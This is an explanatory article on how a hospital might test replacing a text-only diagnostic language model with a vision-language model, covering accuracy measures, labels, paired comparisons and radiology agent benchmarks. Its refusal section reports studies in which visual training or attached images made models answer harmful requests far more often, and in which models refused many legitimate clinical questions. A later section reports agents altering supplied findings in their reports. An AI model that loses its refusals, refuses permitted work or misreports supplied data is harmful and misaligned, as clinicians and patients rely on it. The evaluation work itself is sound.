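# Replacing a text-only language model with a vision-language model in medical diagnosis: how the risks are tested

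## The two kinds of diagnostic system and what the replacement changes

A diagnostic reasoning system is software that takes a hospital's information about a patient and returns a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Many are built around a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. In a text-only system, the model receives the patient's history, the blood results and the radiologist's written report, all as text. A vision-language model still answers in text but also accepts images, so a hospital can give it the radiograph itself.

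Engineers call the central model the backbone. They call the whole process from patient data to suggested diagnosis, including human checks, the pipeline. Replacing the backbone gives the new model a job that a radiologist used to do, though the change can look like a minor upgrade because the system still produces the same kind of list.

### A breathless patient

A hypothetical hospital runs a text-only system in its emergency department. A 76-year-old woman arrives after two days of worsening breathlessness. The system receives her history (chronic lung disease, high blood pressure, swollen ankles), her blood results (including a raised natriuretic peptide, a sign of a strained heart) and the report on her chest radiograph (enlarged heart, a little fluid around the left lung, no sign of pneumonia). It ranks acute heart failure as the most likely diagnosis, followed by a flare-up of the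 lung disease, pneumonia and a clot in the lung. The hospital plans to replace this system with a vision-language model and give it the radiograph itself.

Breathlessness accounts for up to 15% of acute admissions, according to *AI-Based Algorithm to Detect Heart and Lung Disease*, a study protocol, and doctors initially misdiagnose a fifth of patients with acute heart failure. They also often overlook signs of heart failure and pneumonia on chest radiographs, especially in older people with chronic lung disease.

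Real systems come close to the imagined one. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of 79 emergency patients at a Boston hospital and limited it to five ranked diagnoses. Once the record held the emergency doctor's notes, laboratory results and imaging reports, o1 named the right diagnosis or a very close one in 69.6% of cases, against 60.8% and 50.6% for two experienced physicians. *Science* published the final version in April 2026. The researchers stressed that the model relied on text alone, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

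A text-only system still relies on a radiologist who has looked at the images, decided which shadows mattered, named them, ruled others out and left the rest unmentioned. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) encountered this in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, when they built a test from the records of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain. They deleted the radiologists' conclusions, which would have "made the task trivial", and kept only the descriptions of findings. Even then, 791 of the 957 reports on patients with appendicitis stated outright that the appendix was dilated, enlarged or full of fluid. The models in that study belong to the Llama 2 generation and their scores are out of date, but reports still contain the judgements of a trained person, such as "The heart is enlarged". Part of a text-only system's accuracy comes from those judgements.

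Because a text-only system depends on the radiologist's report, it has to wait for that report and cannot recover a finding that the radiologist missed or did not write down. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), whose employer, Harrison.ai, develops radiology models, cite British figures for 2024 in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*. Demand for imaging grew by 8% that year and the radiologist workforce by 4.7%. These are decent reasons to want the replacement, but skill with text may not carry over to images. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) tested a diagnostic system that answered 81% of text questions correctly and 68% of those with images, though the two sets of questions differed.

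### How a radiograph becomes text

Google's MedGemma, an openly available medical model, is a numerical example of the steps. It shares the design of Google's general-purpose Gemma 3, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic for Gemma 3.

Software first resizes the radiograph to 896 by 896 pixels. An image encoder, a separate neural network of about 400 million parameters, divides the image into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch in the context of its surroundings. Averaging neighbouring vectors then reduces the grid to 16 by 16, or 256 vectors. The connector, in this case a single matrix multiplication, converts each vector to the length the language model uses for words. The language model receives the 256 converted vectors together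 with the patient's text and writes its answer.

Converting an image into vectors can lose a good deal of detail. If a radiograph 43 centimetres tall fills the square, each of the 256 vectors represents a patch of chest nearly 3 centimetres across. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the fixed input size can lead to "small objects disappearing", and describes an optional step that cuts large images into crops and encodes each one separately. However, Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) found that many medical image tasks worked reasonably well at half the resolution. The loss probably matters little for detecting an enlarged heart, but more for detecting a thin line of air beside the lung. For CT scans, the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on the successor model, describes a limit of 85 slices per query, with evenly spaced sampling when a study has more.

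Some newer models have no separate visual encoder. Gemma 4 12B passes pixel patches straight to the language model, as *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) describes. The tests in the following sections apply to models with or without a separate encoder, since they need only the model's inputs and outputs.

### How developers train these models

Most developers start from a language model already trained on text. They train the encoder by contrastive learning, in which it sees many images and captions and learns to produce vectors that match the right caption and differ from the wrong ones. Then they join the encoder to the language model, train on images paired with text, and tune the combined model to follow instructions. Mall and colleagues trained their encoder on roughly six million radiology images with reports, and made the wrong captions progressively harder to tell from the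 right one, so that some had almost the same wording but differed clinically. MedGemma's encoder was trained on more than 33 million medical pairs, but 32.6 million of them used patches of microscope slides, not radiology images.

The version of this add-on approach that takes the least compute freezes both the encoder and the language model and trains only a small connector. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) notes that this keeps training simple but prevents the encoder from adapting to what the language model needs. At the other extreme, models learn from images and text together from the first step of training.

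The order in which a model learns text and images seems to matter for a hospital, though the evidence comes from small general-purpose models and is mixed. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and Oxford trained five models on between zero and 800 billion tokens of pure text, then gave each the same 200 billion tokens of mixed text and images. The longer the text-only phase, the less attention the finished model paid to an image when captioning it, which the researchers call "vision laziness". In another experiment, models that were given images later scored worse on visual questions, but they had also seen less image data, so the delay alone may not explain the drop.

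Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, held the amount of image data fixed and found a different trade-off. Adding images late gave a lower prediction error on image captions but a higher one on text. The advantage on captions shrank as models grew and did not lead to better scores on visual benchmarks, while the penalty on text stayed about the same at every size they tried, up to 3.5 billion parameters. An earlier comparison, *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), favoured joint training throughout, though its advantage narrowed with scale. The hospital therefore has reason to suspect that a vision-language model may be worse at text than the model it replaces, and that it may rely on text when it should use the image, even if the vendor says it is "natively multimodal".

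### Fluent answers and three ways to be wrong

At each step the language model computes a probability for every possible next word:

P(next word | image vectors, patient's text, words written so far)

The image is one of several inputs the model uses to predict the next word. Training rewards the model for predicting the words that people wrote, and it can get many of them right by learning which phrases usually follow which patient histories. For a woman with swollen ankles and a raised natriuretic peptide, "the heart is enlarged" is a likely sentence even without the image. The model still produces text in the same confident radiological prose if the encoder passes on vectors from a blurred radiograph or another patient's, or if there are no image vectors at all. Nothing in this procedure prevents an answer unless developers train the model to flag such problems or add a separate check.

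Three kinds of error need separate names. Suppose the woman's radiograph shows only the enlarged heart and the fluid. If the model also reports pneumonia in the right lung, that is a hallucination, a statement about a supplied image that the image does not support. If it leaves out the fluid, that is an omission. If the upload fails and the model describes her radiograph anyway, that is a mirage. The last term comes from *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), which reserves it for descriptions given without any sign of doubt or any hint that the image is hypothetical. The paper distinguishes a mirage from a hallucination because the model invents the premise of the task, here that it has an image to describe, rather than adding false detail to a real task.

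A mirage can be correct. The model might guess the enlarged heart from the patient's history, and a doctor reading the answer would find nothing wrong with it. Comparing the answer with the radiograph exposes hallucinations and omissions, but detecting a mirage requires knowing whether the model received the image.

### Three ways to build the system

The hospital has more options than keeping or replacing its model. MedGemma's family of models happens to contain the parts for all of them.

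In the report-fed design, which the hospital has now, a radiologist interprets the image and a text-only model reasons from the report. MedGemma's 27-billion-parameter text version could serve as the text-only model.

The one-model design gives the history and the image to a single vision-language model, such as MedGemma's 4-billion-parameter version. *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* (Bektaş Aksoy, Günaydın and colleagues, 2026) tested this design with 120 patients at a Turkish lung clinic. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Microsoft Copilot were each given every patient's structured history and chest radiograph and asked for one diagnosis. Because the same model handles both perception and reasoning, a wrong diagnosis does not show which of them failed.

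The reader-plus-text design also splits the work, but software replaces the radiologist. A specialised classifier, trained only to recognise a fixed set of findings in one kind of image, passes on something like "enlarged heart 0.84, fluid 0.91, collapsed lung 0.02", and a text-only model reasons from that. Developers could build such a classifier on MedSigLIP, MedGemma's encoder, which Google also released separately. Staff can inspect the list of findings, but anything outside the classifier's fixed set never reaches the text-only model. Harrison.ai's current products also work from a predefined set of findings, and Mall and colleagues give that restriction as a reason for building a broader model. The later section on pipelines covers which design fails least.

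### Measuring accuracy

Testers always measure accuracy by comparing the model's answers with a reference standard, the answers they treat as correct. The standard may come from a biopsy, a panel of radiologists or a label taken from a report. Bektaş Aksoy and colleagues used the diagnosis that at least two of three lung specialists agreed on. The specialists saw the same form and radiograph as the models, but never met the patient and didn't know the examining doctor's diagnosis. Their diagnosis matched the doctor's in 109 of 120 cases, so even a careful standard can be disputed.

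The usual measures are easiest to explain with invented numbers. Suppose the hospital tests its new model on 1,000 breathless patients, 100 of whom have fluid around a lung according to the reference standard.

| | Fluid present | Fluid absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports fluid | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model reports no fluid | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the finding whom the model calls positive, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model calls negative, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, 85%. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 89%. It can mislead because a model that answered "no fluid" for every patient would score 90%, though its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

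Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If the model assigned 90% confidence to each of its 170 positive calls, about 153 should be correct. Only 80 (47%) are, so the model would be badly overconfident even though its sensitivity and specificity look acceptable.

### Two collections of chest radiographs

Much of the evidence on chest radiographs comes from two public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. MIMIC-CXR contains radiographs and free-text reports from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and CheXpert comes from Stanford. Having radiologists label every image again would cost too much, so software labeled most of the images by searching the reports and marking each finding on a fixed list as present, absent or uncertain, or leaving it blank.

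Such labels reflect how radiologists write reports. A radiologist who has already reported a patient's enlarged heart several times may leave it out of the next report. If testers count that omission as "absent", a model that correctly identifies the enlarged heart is marked wrong. Phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumonia" do not fit a yes-or-no label. The radiologist may also have relied on an earlier scan that the model never receives, or may have been wrong.

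The choice of labels can change a score substantially. In the MedGemma 1.5 report, the original 4-billion-parameter MedGemma has an F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct) of 88.9 on MIMIC-CXR images with labels checked by radiologists, excluding missing and uncertain labels. The same model scores 40.5 with the original labels when missing or uncertain ones are counted as negative. The two sets of test images also differ, so the labels do not account for the whole gap, but a MIMIC-CXR score is hard to interpret without these details. MedGemma was also trained on 231,483 examples from MIMIC-CXR and none from CheXpert, so CheXpert is the better guide to how it would perform on another hospital's radiographs.

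Before the hospital gives the new model its radiographs, it needs answers to these questions:

- Given the same text and no image, does the new model diagnose as well as the old one?
- How does diagnosis from the radiograph compare with diagnosis from the radiologist's report?
- Does the answer depend on the image at all, and what happens when the image is missing?
- Which prevails when the history and the image disagree?
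- How accurate is the model on each finding, and how many findings do its written reports invent or omit?
- Does its stated confidence match how often it is right?
- Where in the pipeline do errors start, and would another design or a clinician's check stop them?

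## Comparing the two models on text alone

Before adding radiographs, the hospital can test the old and new models on the same cases as text. Given the same description of the 76-year-old woman, the vision-language model should do at least as well as the current system. It will have only text when a patient has no radiograph, and even with an image it must use findings such as her swollen ankles and natriuretic peptide level. Training on images usually changes the language model's own parameters, which can damage abilities the pipeline already relies on.

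### MedGemma with and without medical image training

The closest comparison is in Google's *MedGemma Technical Report*, which gives scores for text-only and multimodal versions of the 27-billion-parameter model on six sets of medical questions. MedQA imitates US licensing exams, MedMCQA comes from Indian entrance exams, PubMedQA asks about research abstracts, and AfriMed-QA covers several specialties in African medicine. MMLU Med covers the medical subjects in a general knowledge test. MedXpertQA is a much harder set that Google kept out of training.

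| Test | Questions | Text-only (%) | Multimodal (%) | Loss (points) | 95% range of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 87.7 | 85.3 | 2.4 | −0.3 to 5.1 |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 74.2 | 70.2 | 4.0 | 2.1 to 5.9 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 76.8 | 77.2 | −0.4 | −5.6 to 4.8 |
| MMLU Med | 3,685 | 87.0 | 86.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 to 2.4 |
| MedXpertQA (text) | 2,450 | 25.7 | 23.7 | 2.0 | −0.4 to 4.4 |
| AfriMed-QA | 25 | 84.0 | 72.0 | 12.0 | −11 to 35 |

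The last column follows from the scores and the number of questions. For two scores p₁ and p₂ on n questions, the range is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Only the MedMCQA range excludes zero. The AfriMed-QA drop looks the worst but is the weakest evidence of a real difference, because falling from 84% to 72% on 25 questions means getting 18 right instead of 21. If the two models differed on only three questions, all three would favor the same model by chance one time in four. On the same 25 questions, the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* shows Gemini 3 Pro, Google's larger model, scoring 12 points below the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

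The formula is conservative because it treats the two versions as if they had answered different questions, when in fact they answered the same ones. Only the questions that exactly one version got right show which is better. On MedQA, the multimodal version got about 30 fewer questions right, which would exceed chance if the two versions differed on fewer than about 230 questions in this way. Unrelated errors would produce about 300 such differences, but two versions of one model presumably share many errors, so the MedQA loss may well be real. The MedMCQA loss exceeds chance regardless of how the errors overlap.

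The cause of the loss is harder to identify. Both versions start from Gemma 3, which already accepts images. Google gave the text-only version just post-training, which included distillation (learning to reproduce a larger model's answers) on medical questions. For the multimodal version, Google first tuned the image encoder on medical images, then continued the language model's general training with medical images mixed in and no extra medical text, and finally post-trained it. The comparison therefore measures the effect of more medical image training on a model that could already take images. A hospital replacing a model trained only on text might see a larger or smaller change.

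Training on text can also lower scores. The text-only MedGemma scored 60.2% on MMLU Pro, a general test, against 67.5% for the Gemma 3 model it came from. The multimodal version beat the text-only one on questions about electronic patient records, by 90.5% to 86.3%, but Google had trained only the multimodal version on such records. When Google trained the text-only version on them too, it scored 93.6%. The records were synthetic, and the test questions covered only 19 patients.

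### Differences caused by the test itself

Changes in the test set-up can hide or create a loss as small as two to four points. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* reports that taking the best of five attempts on MedQA, instead of one, raised the text-only version from 87.7% to 89.8% and the multimodal version from 85.3% to 87.0%. A hospital that gave one model five attempts and the other only one could therefore measure a gap of 4.5 points or 0.7 points, depending on which model got five, instead of 2.4 points with one attempt each.

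Google's figures have also changed. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.2% on MedQA and 72.4% on MedMCQA for the text-only version, each more than a point lower than in the earlier report. If the multimodal version's MedMCQA score is still 70.2%, the gap between the two versions on that test falls from 4.0 points to 2.2, which is only just larger than chance would explain.

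Outside testers can get very different results from those the developer reports. *ClinFusion* (2026), which describes a rival medical model, re-ran the multimodal MedGemma 27B and reports 71.4% on MedQA, 14 points below Google's figure. Its score for Gemini 3 Flash was within a point of Google's, so the gap probably comes more from how the testers ran MedGemma than from the questions. The same table lists 6.29% on MedMCQA for the smaller MedGemma 1.5. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the scoring software probably could not read the format of most of its answers. Hospital staff could mistake that kind of failure for a severe loss of medical knowledge.

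### Other models lose less, or nothing

According to *LinguDistill* (2026), turning a language model into a vision-language model often weakens its language ability, even on text-only tasks. The paper's remedy is to use the original language model as a teacher during the visual training. This recovered the lost language and knowledge performance without making the finished model larger or slower.

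Large developers seem able to avoid most of the loss. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) compares Alibaba's model for text, images and sound with what it calls the text-only counterpart. The larger Omni model scored 85.9% on MMLU Pro, against 86.8% for the text-only model, and was slightly ahead on one test of following instructions. On one of two tests with long documents, it scored 57.0% against 62.0%, while on the other the two models scored nearly the same. Patient records can be long, so a hospital should examine results on long cases separately rather than rely on an average score.

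Very small differences in text scores may be due to chance. In *Staying VIGILant* (2026), researchers gave a vision-language model extra training to make it depend more on images, and its scores on two text tests changed by less than 0.2 points. That is smaller than the change of about 0.3 points from repeating the training with different random starting points.

Recent general models that take images also do far better on medical text than many older text-only ones. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives Gemini 3 Pro's scores as 95.1% on MedQA, 86.1% on MedMCQA and 78.2% on the text questions of MedXpertQA, on which the text-only MedGemma scored 25.7%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger text-only model from 2025, scored 91.0% on MedQA in tests by Sellergren and colleagues. These models differ in size, age and training, so the scores don't isolate the effect of images. Still, a hospital with an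 older text-only model could gain on text by switching. For that decision, it needs to know how the candidate compares with its current model, rather than with an otherwise identical model trained without images.

### Changes in what the model refuses

Visual training can change how often a model refuses requests without changing its exam scores. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and early visual training could undo much of that. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, trained Meta's LLaMA-2 Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model, on pictures and text after filtering out unsafe examples of both. On two text-only sets of harmful requests, its rate of harmful answers rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Its other language abilities barely changed, so a test of medical knowledge alone would not have revealed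 the problem.

The original model had also been overcautious. It refused 68% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 19.6% after the visual training. The lower rate would be an improvement for some hospital uses, because a doctor may need to ask how much morphine would suppress a frail patient's breathing.

Lee and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the vectors inside the two models, layer by layer, as they processed harmful requests. In layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to refusals, the similarity between the two models' vectors fell to about 0.5, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Freezing these layers during visual training reduced the damage more than freezing other layers did. The evidence for this explanation is therefore more than a correlation, though the researchers call for further work on it.

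Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave a related explanation in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They found that attaching an image moved a model's internal vectors away from the region its text training had covered. LLaVA-7B, an early open vision-language model, gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of harmful requests in text alone and 61.5% with an image attached. A blank image raised the rate almost as much, to 56.9%. When the researchers shifted the vectors back towards the text region, the rate with the original images fell to 3.15%.

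Newer models behave differently. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, gave ten vision-language models 472 harmful requests, both without an image and with several kinds of image. Whether a model refused depended mainly on the text, and five of the ten refused more than 90% of the requests under every condition. The table shows the results for four of the models.

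| Model | No image (% refused) | Blank image | Ordinary photograph | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 99.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 98.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

Adding an image can therefore raise or lower a model's refusal rate. The researchers chose requests that models usually refuse as text, so refusal rates may be lower for less obvious ones. They did not test the text-only predecessors of these models, so it is unknown whether visual training changed their refusals. Still, the results show that the large rises of 2024 poorly predict how a current model will behave.

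Li and colleagues also paired harmless questions with harmful images. The ten models refused between 0.9% and 6.1% of the questions without an image, and between 3.5% and 41.6% with a harmful image. The study did not use clinical pictures, but a hospital that plans to submit photographs of wounds or injuries should check whether the model refuses to discuss them.

Evidence from medical models is older. Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2025), in *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, tested two versions of LLaVA-Med on requests such as how to use a scan for insurance fraud. The models complied with 72.6% and 61.5% of the harmful requests and refused 2% to 3% of legitimate ones. Showing the first version two examples of proper refusals cut its compliance with harmful requests to 17.9%, but it then refused 30.6% of legitimate questions. In an emergency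 department where only staff use the model, those refusals could do more harm than the remaining compliance with harmful requests.

### Setting up a paired comparison

The hospital should test both models on records of its own past patients, because exam questions are tidier than real records and may have appeared in a model's training data. It can take the records of consecutive breathless patients whose final diagnosis is known and remove anything written after the point when the system would have run. Both models then receive the same history, blood results and radiologist's report, with no image. They should have the same number of attempts and limit on answer length.

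The hospital has probably spent months adjusting its prompts to suit the old model, and the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* notes that changes to prompts sometimes had a significant effect on scores. Staff should therefore adjust the new model's prompt on a separate set of patients, then leave it unchanged during the comparison. They should also count unreadable answers and refusals separately from wrong diagnoses, because each needs a different fix.

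Doctors can mark whether each list of diagnoses contains the right one, without knowing which model wrote it. If another language model does the marking, doctors need to check a sample. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, a text-only study of Gemma and MedGemma models, checked its automatic marker against a manual review of 200 question-and-answer pairs and widened its error ranges to allow for the marker's mistakes.

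For each patient, the hospital records whether each model was right. Let b be the number of patients whom only the old model diagnosed correctly, c the number whom only the new model did, and n the total. The loss and its 95% range are

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Suppose that, among 2,000 patients, only the old model is right for 110 and only the new model is right for 90. The new model's accuracy is then 1 percentage point lower, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 2.4. The difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a loss of more than 2 points. "No significant difference" is therefore the wrong standard. A small enough test will almost always meet it, even if the new model is worse.

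### How large a drop should stop the replacement

A safer rule is to choose the largest acceptable loss in advance and go ahead only if the whole range lies below it. None of these studies sets such a limit for a diagnostic system. Two percentage points is a reasonable starting limit, which means the list misses the diagnosis for one more patient in 50. Under that limit, the model in the example fails or at least needs a larger test.

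The limit determines how many patients the hospital needs. If the models disagree on 10% of patients and are equally good, the new model would pass a test of 2,000 patients about four times in five. It could not pass a test of 500 even if the measured loss were zero, because the range would extend to a loss of nearly 3 points. A limit of 1 point would require almost 8,000 patients.

An average can also hide a dangerous change. If the new model is better at diagnosing flare-ups of lung disease but worse at diagnosing clots in the lung, the average may stay the same. Doctors should read every case in which only the old model listed a condition that could kill within hours. If a pattern repeats among those cases, the hospital should not go ahead with the replacement, whatever the average. It could instead keep the old model for text and get the image findings from separate software.

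Refusals need their own test, with legitimate clinical questions that sound alarming and a smaller set of clearly harmful requests. Staff should run both sets under three conditions, as text alone, with a blank image, and with an ordinary radiograph. If the model refuses none of 300 legitimate questions, its true rate of wrongful refusal is probably below 1%. If the new model wrongly refuses or gives harmful answers clearly more often than the old one, the replacement should wait until the developer fixes the problem.

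The hospital has to repeat these tests after every update. Colasurdo (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, fine-tuned a model that both interprets and generates images. Measures of its general text ability stayed flat after one round of training. After three rounds in sequence, its error in predicting ordinary text was 10 to 100 times that of the original model. Smaller changes occur in released medical models. Between MedGemma 4B and its successor, MedGemma 1.5 4B, the MedQA score rose from 64.4% to 69.1% while the PubMedQA score fell from 73.4% to 67.6%.

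## Comparing diagnosis from a written report with diagnosis from the image

Once the new model has passed the text-only comparison, the hospital can test the effect of replacing the written report with the image. The same model diagnoses the same patients twice, with the same history and blood results, but receives the radiologist's written findings the first time and the radiograph the second. Suppose the model ranks heart failure first for the 76-year-old woman when it receives the words "enlarged heart", but not when it has to find the enlarged heart in the image. The change of input then caused the drop in rank. Each study below covers part of this comparison.

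### AI agents at a radiology workstation

Maksudov, Curran and colleagues (2026), in *ABRA*, measured a very large gap between the two kinds of input. They tested ten AI agents, language models that call software tools and use the results, inside a working radiology viewer. The 21 tools let an agent scroll through slices, change the contrast, request an image, draw on it and submit a report. Each agent starts with an instruction and a short description of the viewer's state but no image, so it has to request every image it wants.

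The benchmark has 655 tasks of eight types, built from chest CT and breast MRI scans in three public collections. In the easiest tasks, the agent must move to a given slice or look up the date of a scan. In harder ones, it must outline a nodule (a small spot in the lung), fill in a breast MRI report, or find a lesion that has appeared since an earlier scan.

The nodule and breast tasks each come in two versions. In the image-only nodule task, the agent requests a slice as a picture and draws a shape by giving its pixel coordinates. In the oracle condition, the agent cannot request images but can query a simulated detector that returns the nodule's correct outline. The outline uses the same pixel coordinates as the drawing tool, so the agent only has to go to the right slice and copy it. For the breast report, the oracle returns the affected side, the number of lesions, whether they take up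 contrast dye, and the BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious the findings are. The agent copies these into a form.

A nodule outline scores between 0 and 1 based on how much it overlaps the outline radiologists drew. The breast score is a weighted average over the form's fields.

| Model | Nodule, oracle | Nodule, image only | Breast report, oracle | Breast report, image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
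| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
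| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The agents had little trouble using the viewer. On the image-only nodule task, every model scored at least 0.89 for execution, which measures whether its tool calls worked and made sense. When the task named the slice, as most did, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always drew on the correct slice, but its shapes were typically 116 pixels from the centre of a nodule with a radius of about 6 pixels.

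Claude's 0.64 on the breast report is harder to interpret because an agent can earn much of that score by guessing. The side counts for 25% of the score, the BI-RADS category for 30%, the number of lesions for 20%, contrast uptake for 15% and the lesion's quadrant for 10%. A category that is one grade off earns half marks. Suppose every patient had a single lesion that took up contrast. An agent that always reported one lesion with contrast uptake, guessed the side, put the category one grade off and got every quadrant wrong would average 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.625 without looking at a scan. Maksudov and colleagues also warn that guessing the common answers can produce competitive scores on this task.

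### What the gap does and does not locate

In the oracle comparison, the same models complete the task when they are given the findings, so their failures evidently don't come from an inability to follow the instructions or operate the tools. Maksudov and colleagues conclude that perception is the limiting step, and their other results fit that. When agents had to find a new lesion on a follow-up CT, no model scored above 0.02, and in cases with a single new lesion the typical error was 13 to 18 centimetres.

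But perception covers several abilities. To outline a nodule, a model has to notice it, distinguish it from a blood vessel and give its position in pixel coordinates. A model that could do the first two but not the third would score close to zero. The hospital's system never has to draw anything, so a score of 0.02 does not mean that Claude would recognise an enlarged heart in only 2% of radiographs. The benchmark contains no tasks on reading plain radiographs, and its nodules come from only nine patients. The two versions of the nodule task are also not strictly matched case by case, since there are 51 oracle tasks and 151 image-only ones.

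The scores near 1.00 don't show that a model would reason well from a radiologist's report, because the oracle tasks require copying rather than diagnosis. The scores also assume a detector that never makes a mistake, and no such detector is available to hospitals.

Some models made errors even when copying. Gemini 3 Pro queried the oracle for every breast report but submitted no report in 42% of tasks. Kimi K2.5 changed the lesion's quadrant in 62% of its reports and still scored 0.94, because the quadrant has little weight in the score. Gemma 4 altered the supplied outline in 43.5% of the single-slice tasks. A hospital that sends findings from separate software to a language model therefore needs to check that the model's answer reports them unchanged.

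Two other papers support the view that perception is a weak point. *RadSight* (2026) traces the errors of medical vision-language models from clinical tasks down to basic visual ones and finds a bottleneck in low-level perception, though it also proposes its own model as the remedy. *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues* (2026) scores models on published case reports. OpenAI's o4-mini had an F1 score of 0.35 for the final diagnosis under strict marking, but only 0.17 for image findings under lenient marking. A Claude model scored 0.25 and 0.11 on the same measures. Both models were better at naming the disease than at describing the image findings, which can happen when the patient's history already points to the diagnosis.

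### Ten models on hospital inpatients

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) report much more favourable results in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*. They collected the records of 539 inpatients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg, about a quarter of whom had respiratory conditions. They gave ten models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI the history, vital signs and laboratory results as text, along with the scans and radiographs. The models also received the radiologists' reports, which the researchers had converted to images of pages.

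Pairs of senior specialists reviewed 300 of the cases and agreed on a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and the reasoning. The researchers had chosen 139 of these cases largely at random and the other 161 because the models and the ward doctors disagreed most about them.

A jury of three language models then compared each answer with the specialists' and scored its diagnosis, alternative diagnoses, reasoning and patient safety from 1 to 5. The safety score estimates the risk to the patient if treatment followed that answer's diagnosis instead of the specialists', with 1 meaning that critical harm is likely. The jury's scores were about a point lower than the specialists' own, but its ranking of answers matched theirs better than a second human panel's did.

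All ten models' diagnoses scored higher than those ward doctors had recorded during the patients' stay. On safety, the models averaged between 2.98 and 3.50, and the ward doctors' diagnoses 2.54. The six best models had very low scores in 10% to 11% of cases and the other four in 15% to 18%, compared with 20% to 23% for the ward doctors. The models also led in the largely random group, where the weakest model scored 3.06 for diagnosis and the ward doctors 2.88, so the choice of difficult cases does not explain the lead. Cost mattered little, since GPT-5 Mini came within 5% of the best model at about two cents per case.

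The comparison is not quite fair to the doctors, who worked under time pressure and wrote their notes for colleagues rather than to be marked. The models received a complete record that the researchers had assembled and proofread afterwards. Still, the models did better on every measure and in both groups of patients, which is good evidence that they could help on such a ward.

The researchers also asked their most senior doctors to review 20 cases in which the models disagreed most with the specialist panels. Measured against the senior doctors' diagnoses, nine of the ten models scored higher than the panels. GPT-5.1 averaged 3.29, the panels 2.57 and the ward 2.25. Some of the models' apparent errors were therefore probably the panels'. But cases chosen for extreme disagreement will include unusually many panel mistakes, so the result doesn't show that the models are better than specialists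 in general. The senior doctors also saw the models' answers before deciding, which could have swayed them.

The models had the radiologists' reports in all of these tests. Their good results therefore support giving a model the report and the images together, but do not show how a model would perform without the report.

### When the reports became unreadable

An accident in the same study came closer to testing that question. Bassett and colleagues discovered that they had first supplied the reports as 128 × 128 pixel images, too small for a person to read, although they had supplied the scans and radiographs correctly. They reran all the cases with readable reports and published both sets of scores for seven models.

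Six of the seven models did worse without readable reports. On the overall 1-to-5 score, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 3.28 to 2.90 and GPT-5 Mini from 3.26 to 3.05. Three others lost about 0.15 points, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost 0.09. Claude 4.1 Opus's score did not change. With readable reports, the best and worst of the ten models were only half a point apart, so Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from near the top of the ranking to the level of the weakest models.

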